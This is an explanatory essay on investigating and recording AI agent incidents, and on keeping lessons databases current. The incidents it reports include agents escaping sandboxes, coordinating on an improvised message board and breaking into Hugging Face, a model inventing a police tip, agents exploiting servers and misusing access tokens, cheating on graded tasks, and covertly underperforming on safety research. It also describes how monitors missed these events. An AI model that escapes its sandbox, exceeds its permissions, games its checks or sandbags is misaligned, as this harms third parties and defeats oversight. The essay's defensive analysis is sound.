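Investigators depend heavily on memory after a human failure, but when an agent fails, its log already contains much of the context that an engineer would leave out of a written account.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the records an investigator needs for each kind of cause. It sorts causes into three groups, modelled on methods accident investigators use for human error.

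| Group | What it covers | Records that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to its tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documents and logs of changes to the system |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent gets or lacks | User prompts, web pages and other outside text; each tool's version, functions, access requirements, state and errors |
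| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act | The model's reasoning text, responses and actions |

The model's reasoning text, its actions and the times of events help with all three groups. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the exact model version, its settings and some form of access to the model. Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" only to sort visible mistakes, not to claim that agents think as people do. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook an existing payment page (observation), miss that a subscription means billing people every month (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out error handling (action).

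The remedy depends on which of these errors the model made. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an e-mail with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. Ezell and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell from the public advisories whether the model mistook the hidden text for its user's request or recognized it as outside text and obeyed anyway. In the first case, a deployer should mark outside text more clearly. In the second, clearer marking would do little, and the model needs different training or a filter on what it can send. The model's reasoning text might show which happened, although it does not always reflect what drove the model's behavior.

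Ezell and colleagues' framework has no category for the people who approved a deployment or skipped a review, although the aviation scheme they cite as a precedent has separate levels for supervision and for the organization's own practices. Sidhu and colleagues would preserve some of this organizational information, including design changes after launch, documented safeguards, and the paths for approving a decision or raising a concern. An agent log will contain little of it, so somebody has to write it down.

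### What the report forms ask for

Official report forms decide which circumstances survive, and the main ones differ a good deal.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 to let governments compare incidents of every kind across countries. Its 29 criteria cover the harm, the people affected and the economic setting as well as the data, model and task. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a shorter set of components for compulsory reports. Sidhu and colleagues summarize them as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the surrounding context. "Technical data" could mean an agent's full list of permissions or a one-line note that a chatbot was involved.

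The European Commission's process requires the most detail about causes. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must report the chain of events, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, and include a root cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues looked at a draft, the EU had not yet explained how to conduct this analysis or what information to base it on. The final code, from July 2025, is more specific. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards.

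But the Commission's form is only for serious incidents, those involving death or comparably grave harm, while CSET would also take reports of near misses. The form with the most demanding questions about causes therefore applies to the fewest events. Most agent incidents so far have done little damage, so developers would not have to fill in that form for them, even when they could learn much from what happened.

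Public databases face a harder problem because they often must rely on what others have published. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, which seldom include logs or tool permissions. Sorting incidents into categories then removes more detail. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which two accidents involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. One followed unexpected braking, and the other a misread stop sign. A coarse scheme would file both as collisions with the same technical cause, so an engineer could not tell from the label which part of the system to fix.

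### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic described cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

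The best example for a lesson record is a false tip about a murder, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes in detail. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

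One of the random pages described an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a culprit. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form. Philadelphia police later found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

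Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation fits the other examples well. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool, it found a script on the server that would return any file. It used the script to read the script's own code, found a flaw in it and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

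The tip is different because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic says the model was apparently just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone to reach a goal, though it adds that this view may change. Anyone who filed the tip under persistence would conclude that agents need training to stop when they are blocked, which is good advice for the university case but would not have prevented the tip.

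The news coverage shows how quickly the useful part of a lesson can be lost. Bot Mutiny quotes the task and the gap in the instructions. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) includes the task and the persistence explanation but leaves out the instructions. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, mentions only that the model was being tested. Short news stories have other purposes, so it would be unfair to judge them as lesson records. But a database editor who had only the last two could not record the most useful cause, the missing rule.

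### One line and one record

As a maxim, the lesson might read:

*Do not let test agents submit forms on live websites.*

This lesson is better than many stored ones because it names an action and a setting. But a reader who adds only "do not submit forms" to an agent's instructions has forbidden just one act, and the next agent may post in a chat window or upload a file. Another reader might forget the word "test" and apply the rule to an agent whose job is to submit customers' insurance claims.

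A fuller record of the same event could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Event | On July 18, 2026, an agent sent the police an invented witness statement about an unsolved homicide |
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 (a complete record would add the exact build and settings) |
| Task | Make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out |
| Instructions | No logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions; no rule about other forms |
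| Tools | Web access that allowed the agent to fill in and send forms (a complete record would add each tool's name and version) |
| Permissions | Live websites that belonged to strangers; no technical block stopped this submission |
| Trigger | A random page contained a tip form, and sending a tip is an obvious example task for such a page |
| What limited the harm | The tip ended up as spam and did not reach the police |
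| Likely cause | The task invited made-up content, and the list of forbidden acts did not cover sending it |
| Lesson | If an agent invents its own tasks, run it on copies of websites. If it has to use live ones, make the software block every submission except to sites whose owners have agreed |
| Do not apply when | A user has asked the agent to send a particular form with true details; the site is a copy or belongs to the tester; or the agent can only read |

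The last row does the most to prevent misuse, but it is also the row writers are most likely to skip, because they have to imagine settings other than their own. The cause given in the "likely cause" row is only as reliable as the evidence for it, and somebody still has to test it.

A record like this also helps a reader compare cases. Fortune mentions another incident in Anthropic's report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". The maxim fits both events, but a reader could check the instructions field to see whether that model had been told to stop. If it had been and ignored the instruction, better instructions would not be enough, and the case for a technical block would be much stronger.

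Anthropic's response was broader than the lesson in the record. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This makes sense for Anthropic, which also had a model running commands on a university's server, something a block on forms would not have prevented. For a small deployer with one read-only research agent, copying the measure would make the agent useless and prevent very little.

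The drawback of full records is their length. The table above has roughly 200 words and the maxim has ten. At 250 words a minute, a thousand such records would take more than 13 hours to read, while a thousand maxims would take 40 minutes. The sensible arrangement is to show people the maxim first, with the conditions under which it does not apply and a link to the full record.

### What to hold back

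Some details do harm when they become public. Agent logs can contain customers' names, messages and passwords, and removing the names may not be enough, because researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data. A precise account of how Claude got into the university's server would show other intruders how to do it if the flaw were still there. If a developer publishes details that an affected organization wanted withheld, the organization may be less willing to help with the next investigation. Anthropic cites both the risk of exposing weaknesses in organizations' systems and the organizations' own requests as reasons for leaving them unnamed and cutting detail.

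These are good reasons, but they don't explain everything the report leaves out. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs in which the behavior appeared. Without these figures, a deployer can't tell whether to expect a false form once in a hundred runs or once in ten million, which greatly affects how much prevention is worth. Publishing them would not expose anyone's server. Anthropic had not finished its review in October, so it could not give final numbers, but a provisional count would have been better than none.

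Missing names also make it hard to tell incidents apart. Stan, citing the New York Times, writes that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. This could be the same incident that Fortune describes as involving an unnamed government website, but the two articles alone don't give enough detail to confirm it. A database editor who relied on them could record one event twice or merge two events into one.

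Careful redaction can avoid some of these losses. When Anthropic quoted the tip, it replaced the street with "the street named on the page". This hides the location but preserves the important fact that the model took the detail from the page it was reading. A plain black bar would have hidden both. The lawyer in the refund story could have done the same by writing "a payment service that does not ignore repeated requests" instead of "a third-party service".

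Software companies often wait to publish the details of a security flaw until they have fixed it, and a developer could do the same with a flaw that an agent exploited. Waiting works less well for privacy, because a customer's medical history is just as sensitive after the fix.

For material that should never become public, the best partial answer is tiered access, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report contain the model version, basic information about the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete logs and system documents and show them to investigators on request. For severe incidents, investigators could also get access to the model itself, perhaps on the developer's premises, to rerun what happened.

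This requires the logs to still exist when somebody asks for them. At the time of that paper, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. Anthropic found the police tip 72 days after the model sent it, so a deployer that kept logs for 30 days would have had none left from the incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions.

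Tiered access also gives ordinary deployers the least detail, though they are the ones who have to change something. Investigators who see the full log can partly make up for this by describing the conditions that mattered in plain words in the public version. For example, a reader can learn from the false tip without seeing Anthropic's whole prompt if they know that the instructions prohibited five kinds of action and that sending an ordinary form was not one of them.

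## How lessons go out of date

A full record of an incident describes the model, tools and permissions that a deployer had at the time. Once those change, the lesson may no longer be true. Organizations also lose lessons that are still true, because people leave or fall out of practice. Economists have spent decades trying to measure that loss in shipyards and aircraft factories.

### How fast factories forget

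During the Second World War, US shipyards built 2,580 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a single basic design. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, reviews the research on them. Between December 1941 and December 1944 the labor that went into each ship fell by 55%, and economists put much of this down to experience. In 1990 Argote, Beckman and Epple asked how long such experience lasts. Their model is now the usual one:

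K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, measured in ships. q(t−1) is the number of ships finished in the previous month, and λ is the fraction of the old stock that survives a month. If λ is 1, every ship a yard has ever built counts equally, but if λ is below 1, ships count for less the longer ago they were built.

Suppose that λ, the share of experience a yard keeps from one month to the next, is 0.75, and that the yard has 16 ships' worth of experience. If it finishes four ships a month, it keeps 12 and adds four, so it stays at 16. If it stops building, it has 12 left after one month, nine after two, and about half a ship's worth after a year.

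Using data from 13 shipyards, Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its experience from one month to the next (λ ≈ 0.75). By their estimate, only 3.2% of the experience a yard had at the start of a year was left at the end (0.75¹² ≈ 0.032).

Later work suggests that much less knowledge was lost than this estimate implies. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) rebuilt the data from records in the US National Archives and could therefore account for changes in what the yards were building. The new rates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". The essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo that gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave between 48% and 69% of the knowledge after a year. That figure is second-hand, but Thompson's own summary allows for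 no forgetting at all, so the often-quoted estimate that only 3% is left after a year is probably far too low.

The best-known estimate from another industry is for the Lockheed L-1011, an airliner. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the labor hours for each of the 250 planes that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Hours fell steadily until plane 112, which took 226,000, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose, even though Lockheed had built more planes by then. A model without forgetting could not explain the rise, but one with forgetting fitted the data well. It estimated that 96% of the stock of experience remains after a month (λ = 0.96), which leaves 61% after a year. On Benkard's estimates, doubling that stock cuts labor by 35% to 40%, so a year without production would make the next plane take roughly 36% to 43% more work.

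Benkard thinks turnover was a large part of the cause. Lockheed's output varied between four and 42 planes a year, with layoffs in the slow years, and under the union contract one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had not done before. An organization can therefore lose knowledge through layoffs and job changes even if no individual worker forgets anything.

This estimate has critics too. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked on the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, at McDonnell Douglas. They added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the model. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines sometimes ask the factory to pull parts for them from unfinished planes. Once these factors were included, forgetting explained nothing more about the MD-80's costs. For the L-1011, forgetting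 still mattered, but much less. The L-1011 result is weaker than the MD-80 result because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute.

| Estimate | Product | Retained each month | Left after a year without production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | About 75% | 3% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports it | Liberty ships | 94% to 97% | 48% to 69% |
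| Thompson, own summary | Liberty ships | Possibly 100% | Possibly everything |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | 96% | 61% |

These rates don't carry over directly to safety lessons. They are inferred from labor hours and describe skill at work that people repeat all the time. People get almost no practice applying a lesson about a rare failure, so they may well forget it faster than they forget how to fit a wing.

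### Lessons that stop being true

Some of the apparent forgetting Benkard measured came from a change in the product. In 1978 Lockheed began building a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage, and only about 70% of the production tasks were common to both versions. The workers remembered how to build the old plane, but some of that knowledge did not apply to the new one. Benkard's model overstated forgetting when it did not account for the difference between versions.

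Fighter aircraft show a similar pattern. Bongers found that the cost of the F-35A, which shares its production line with two other versions, fell by about 9% with each doubling of output, compared with about 14% for two earlier fighters. With only three aircraft in the comparison, the difference could easily have other causes.

A lessons database needs to preserve advice that people might forget and remove advice that has gone stale. Mars Polar Lander may be a case of forgetting, because the advice to keep sending data during critical moments was as good in 1999 as when engineers first learned it from Mars Observer. A written entry helps here because it remains after those engineers resign or retire. The retailer's refund agent could produce a case of staleness. If the payment service were upgraded to ignore duplicate requests, "We switched off automatic retries" would be good advice in March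 but cause failed refunds in September, and the entry would stay in the database until somebody removed it.

Suppose that nobody does, that a database gains 20 true entries a month, and that each true entry has a 5% chance of becoming false each month (both figures are invented). The number of true entries then follows the shipyard equation, with λ = 0.95.

| Age of the database | Entries | Still true | Share still true |
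| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 240 | 184 | 77% |
| 2 years | 480 | 283 | 59% |
| 5 years | 1,200 | 382 | 32% |
| 10 years | 2,400 | 399 | 17% |

The number of true entries never exceeds 400, because at that point 20 expire each month and only 20 arrive. The total keeps growing, which looks like progress in an annual report, but a reader who picks an entry at random is increasingly likely to get bad advice. NASA managers complained that their system was outdated.

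People once had to throw records away because they ran out of space. As *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations* points out, storage has not been a real constraint for decades, so organizations now have to choose to remove records. *Managing Organizational Forgetting* likewise distinguishes accidental forgetting, which usually destroys valuable knowledge, from intentional forgetting, which can help. Most lessons databases have a procedure for adding entries but no comparable procedure for removing them.

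### Why agents make this worse

The joint US military found the same fault in its transport planning exercises for more than a decade. Few statements about how a particular AI model behaves will stay true that long, because developers replace models quickly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security startup Gray Swan, lists reports dated between November 10 and 18, 2026, on five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

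*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

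OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The figures for Anthropic's models and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

To see what the differences mean for a stored lesson, suppose a deployer spends two hours repairing the damage from each undetected cheat. The last column then shows the average repair time per task if nobody checks.

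| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Average loss per unchecked task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 1 minute |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 1 minute |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each | 5 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 10 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 22 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 61 minutes |
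| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 75 minutes |

"Have a person check every finished task" is a good lesson for a deployer that runs Gemini 3.8 Flash, if a check takes 15 minutes and catches the cheating. If the deployer switches to Gemini 4 Neon, the same check takes more time than it saves. The check would be worthwhile again with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan lists only six days earlier than Neon. The company's name, or even "Gemini 4", is therefore too broad a label for this lesson. Cheating rates on a deployer's own tasks could also be quite different from those in Gray Swan's scenarios, and a cheat that deletes customer data does far more harm than the loss of two hours.

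The gaps are not always big. The two Claude models have the same rate, and the two GPT-6.2 models have very similar rates. But a deployer can't know before testing whether a new model will resemble the old one.

A newer model can also have faults that its predecessor lacked. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. If someone had tested Sol for this fault and filed "not a problem in OpenAI's models", that entry would have been wrong about Astra. OpenAI saw the gap grow during reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for results)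 but did not find the exact cause, so a deployer had little chance of predicting it.

A developer's results can change a lot from one model to the next. The trade news site Forkast reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before. The GPT-6.2 models then had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. The tests differ, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, competent testing in 2026 could have led a database to record both that OpenAI's agents cheat unusually often and that they hardly ever cheat.

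Changes to tools and permissions are harder to spot than a new model because nobody announces them. An entry might list prompt injection as a minor worry for an agent, since the agent can only read. That stops being true when an engineer lets the agent send e-mail, and the engineer has no reason to think of the entry. Sidhu and colleagues propose that deployers keep a history of changes in an agent's permissions and task specifications. They intend it for investigators, but software could also compare the history with the conditions in stored lessons and flag lessons whose conditions no longer hold.

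Even the categories in a database can go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by technology and dates from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the scheme every year would fix that, but then nobody could compare one year's counts with the next. If the database keeps the original descriptions, a current AI model can at least re-sort all the old entries whenever the scheme changes.

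### Lessons that outlast a model

Some lessons about last year's agents still apply because old models stay in use, often because they are cheap or because a deployer has already tested them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false police tip in July 2026, had been out since the previous October, and Anthropic had much stronger models by then. A deployer that still runs Gemini 3.8 Flash needs the lesson about checking every task, whatever Google has released since.

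Many lessons are also about the agent's surroundings more than the model, such as keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach, giving it a read-only account unless it has to write, and stating which actions it may take on other people's websites. These would have been good advice for every agent so far, and most are good advice for new employees too.

An editor can often make a short-lived lesson last by changing what it is about. One lesson from the deleted file in Gray Swan's test might be "This model deletes other teams' files", but that may be wrong after the next release. The editor could replace it with "In shared storage, let an agent delete only files that belong to its own team", which removes the danger for any model. This rule also takes little effort to apply, so it remains sensible when the risk per task falls to 1%.

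A lesson can be so general that it stays true but helps nobody, such as "Be careful with permissions." The best entries probably contain both a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model and a dated note of which models made it necessary.

### Keeping entries current

The record of the false police tip in the previous section would need a few more fields before anyone could maintain it. They might look like this.

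| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | Seen in Claude Haiku 4.5; other models not yet tested |
| Depends on | The agent makes up its own tasks, can reach live websites and can submit forms |
| Owner | The head of agent testing |
| Next review | In six months, or at once if the model, the task, the instructions or the web tool changes |
| Retest | Give the new model the same task and instructions on copies of web pages with forms, and count the invented submissions |
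| Retire when | The software blocks every submission to outside websites |
| If retired | Keep the entry and the reason, and reopen it if anyone removes the block |

The version field should list the models that someone has tested, including those that did not show the fault. Without negative results, a reader can't tell a model that passed from one that nobody tested. Gray Swan does something close to this. It publishes a separate report for each model, gives the measurement date on each chart and keeps a log of changes.

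The owner of an entry should be a job role rather than a named person, because people move on. NASA broke up its project teams soon after launch, so an entry in a project manager's name would soon have had nobody to maintain it.

Reviews take staff time, and the shipyard equation can be used to estimate roughly how much. Suppose someone checks each entry in the invented database above on every anniversary of its filing and removes it if it no longer holds. The share of true entries then settles at about 77%. Without the checks, it would fall to 32% after five years and keep falling. This takes about 520 checks a year, or 130 hours at 15 minutes each. Checking every three months would hold the share at 95% but take about 420 hours a year. It makes more sense to set the interval by what the lesson depends on, such as every few months for a note about one model's behavior and every few years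 for advice about backups.

Setting a review date is not enough by itself, as NATO's experience suggests. Its lessons portal tracked the stage each entry had reached, but many entries still stalled. A missed review should therefore have a consequence. If the date passes without a review, the software could stop showing the lesson to engineers when they make decisions, keep it in the searchable archive with a warning, and notify the owner's manager. Hiding a lesson about a rare disaster would be risky, so a few entries should stay in force until someone withdraws them.

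AI agents are unusually easy to retest. NASA couldn't rerun a Mars landing with a different crew of engineers, but a deployer that has saved the task, instructions and tools can give them to a new model the same afternoon. Twenty runs can easily miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand, so a clean retest is a better reason to drop a laborious precaution, such as having a person check everything, than to remove a block that takes little effort to keep.

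The reason for retiring an entry matters. If the advice was wrong from the start, everyone who followed it should undo what they did. If the developer repaired the fault, the editor should retire the entry only for the repaired version, because deployers on the old version still need it. If a technical block has made the advice unnecessary, someone who doesn't know why the block is there may later remove it to speed things up.

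Old advice also survives in copies. The subtitle of *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations* stresses removing the cues that prompt an old routine. For a deployer, those cues include checklists, default settings, training slides and the instruction files that agents read. Withdrawing the database entry changes none of them. If the entry lists where people have used its advice, its owner has a chance of finding them all.

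## How agent incidents come to be noticed

People have to notice an incident before they can record a lesson from it. Noticing is harder with agents, because a company may run thousands of them at once, and an agent that has broken its limits can still hand in a finished task. In 2026 several organizations found out what their own agents had done only weeks or months later. In the best-known case, though, staff saw the warning signs early and let the work continue.

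### Six weeks of warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for its answers. They were supposed to stay in sandboxes, isolated environments without access to the open internet. Two documents that OpenAI published on August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, show that the company had several chances to stop them.

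The incident began during training, with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On May 12 an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26 agents were also using a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

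On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Agents then used the server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. Responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights on it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and told its maker about the flaw. The rebuild unintentionally wiped the message board. The leaders of the response didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8 agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

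Between July 10 and July 13, agents got into Hugging Face using passwords and access keys that its users had left exposed online, along with flaws the agents found in the platform. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

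Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (The Decoder, citing Reuters, dates the companies' first communication to around July 20, which may mean their first about OpenAI's agents.) On July 19 an OpenAI monitor flagged odd activity on the company's systems. Investigators traced it to files the agents had stored elsewhere, found Hugging Face credentials among them, and linked the agents to the attack on July 20.

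OpenAI was somewhat lucky to get the July 19 alert. The activity that triggered it was aimed at OpenAI's own machines and had played no part in the break-in. If the agents had left those machines alone, the alert might not have come. But Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so they would probably have contacted OpenAI soon anyway.

### Why the warnings led to nothing

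OpenAI's explanation is thin. It says that the leaders of the July response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages, and that the company is still reviewing how it handled the earlier signs. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter post says they "should have". "Should have" is fairer, because by June 27 responders knew that agents were coordinating through an improvised channel and moving through the network, which was enough to justify pausing a test.

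One likely reason for the inaction is that the test was about hacking. A network scan is alarming in most offices, but during a hacking test it looks like an agent doing its job. Responders can learn very little from a hacking alert in that setting unless it also identifies the target.

Knowledge of the message board was also scattered. One team saw it in late May and responders saw it again on June 27, but the people in charge on July 5 saw an outage and a compromised server. This resembles the retrieval neglect at NASA, except that the forgotten observation was eight days old. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behavior doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A note attached to the server's records, saying that agents were leaving each other messages there, would have reached whoever opened the next incident on that server.

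In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also defining which behaviors staff must escalate and who may stop or restart a run.

The other main change is wider use of monitors that read a model's reasoning text. OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had by then studied this incident and improved its methods for detecting such behavior. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it. One team saw the forbidden internet access in May, about 46 days before the break-in, which is far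 more warning than the monitor would have given.

### What turned up in old records

After July, developers and outside researchers began searching for incidents that everyone had missed. By September 25, OpenAI had disclosed dozens that involved third parties (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). In one, agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted them, and two people briefed on the matter said the company was still working out the extent of its agents' activity (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

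A day later Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes (summarized in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Marcus (2026) notes in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Many may turn out to be trivial, so the figure is better read as the number of episodes under review than as a count of incidents.

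Anthropic had made its own disclosures on July 30, about security tests it ran with the testing company Irregular. According to the AI Incident Database, one research model could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the real internet and broke into a real company's application. It stopped after recognizing that the host was real. Test designers can cause such mix-ups without knowing it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers had chosen a fictional company name for one evaluation and only recently discovered that it matched a real domain. Anthropic disclosed more cases in October, including the false police tip.

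People with no access to any developer's logs found some of the oldest traces of agent incidents. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, 2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had been sending requests through the service to get around limits on their internet access, and the service had published the results. The researchers, several of them from the nonprofit lab Transluce, found such activity from March 6, 2026 onward and weaker signs of it from November 2025.

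In three cases in May and June, agents tried to hack a website after failing to get data from it by normal means. Their tasks had nothing to do with security. One target was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. The researchers linked that attempt to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own.

Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three attempts had worked, but warned that their records were incomplete. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that an agent had gained unauthorized access to non-public government information. The two accounts probably describe some of the same activity. If so, the public traces showed the attempt but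 not its success.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also reported failed attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada. This time the researchers would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) dates the attempt on the Education Department site to June 17 and Transluce's warning to the department to September 25. Agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests on June 17, and the department's later review found no effect on its services.

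### Who notices, and how late

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was much quicker to notice an incident of its own. From July 25 to 28, agents in its hacking tests acted against real people and organizations. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test attempts, none of them successful as far as AISI knows. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and then notified the code-hosting company GitHub and others. The Hugging Face affair had been public for a week by then, which may have made the staff more alert.

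| Event (2026) | Who noticed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training, May 26 | An OpenAI team | Almost none, but nobody stopped the agents |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
| Agents act against real targets in AISI's tests, July 25 to 28 | AISI's security team | At most 3 days |
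| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 18 | Anthropic | 72 days |
| Hacking attempt on a US Education Department site, June 17 | Transluce | 100 days until the department heard of it |
| First clear agent traffic through the scanning service, March 6 | Transluce | 201 days until publication |

The long delays in this table mostly reflect when people started looking. Anthropic had a record of the false tip from the day its model sent it, and could have found it that evening if anyone had been looking for such incidents. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so it understates how long incidents go unnoticed.

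Automated monitors and staff miss incidents for different reasons. Monitors are fast, but the three alerts at OpenAI in June and July all concerned ordinary security symptoms: a scan, an outage and strange account activity. Nobody had set those monitors to detect agents leaving each other notes. Staff can spot something odd that no rule describes, as the OpenAI team did in May, but that depends on who is looking and whether anyone listens to them.

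In a 2025 study of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI models, Yan and colleagues found that people had reported 38.3% of them, even though the services were professionally monitored. The incidents were faults in the services themselves, such as outages and bad output, not agents exceeding their limits. People's share could well be higher for agents, because software can easily detect a server that has stopped responding, while an agent doing the wrong thing can appear to be running normally.

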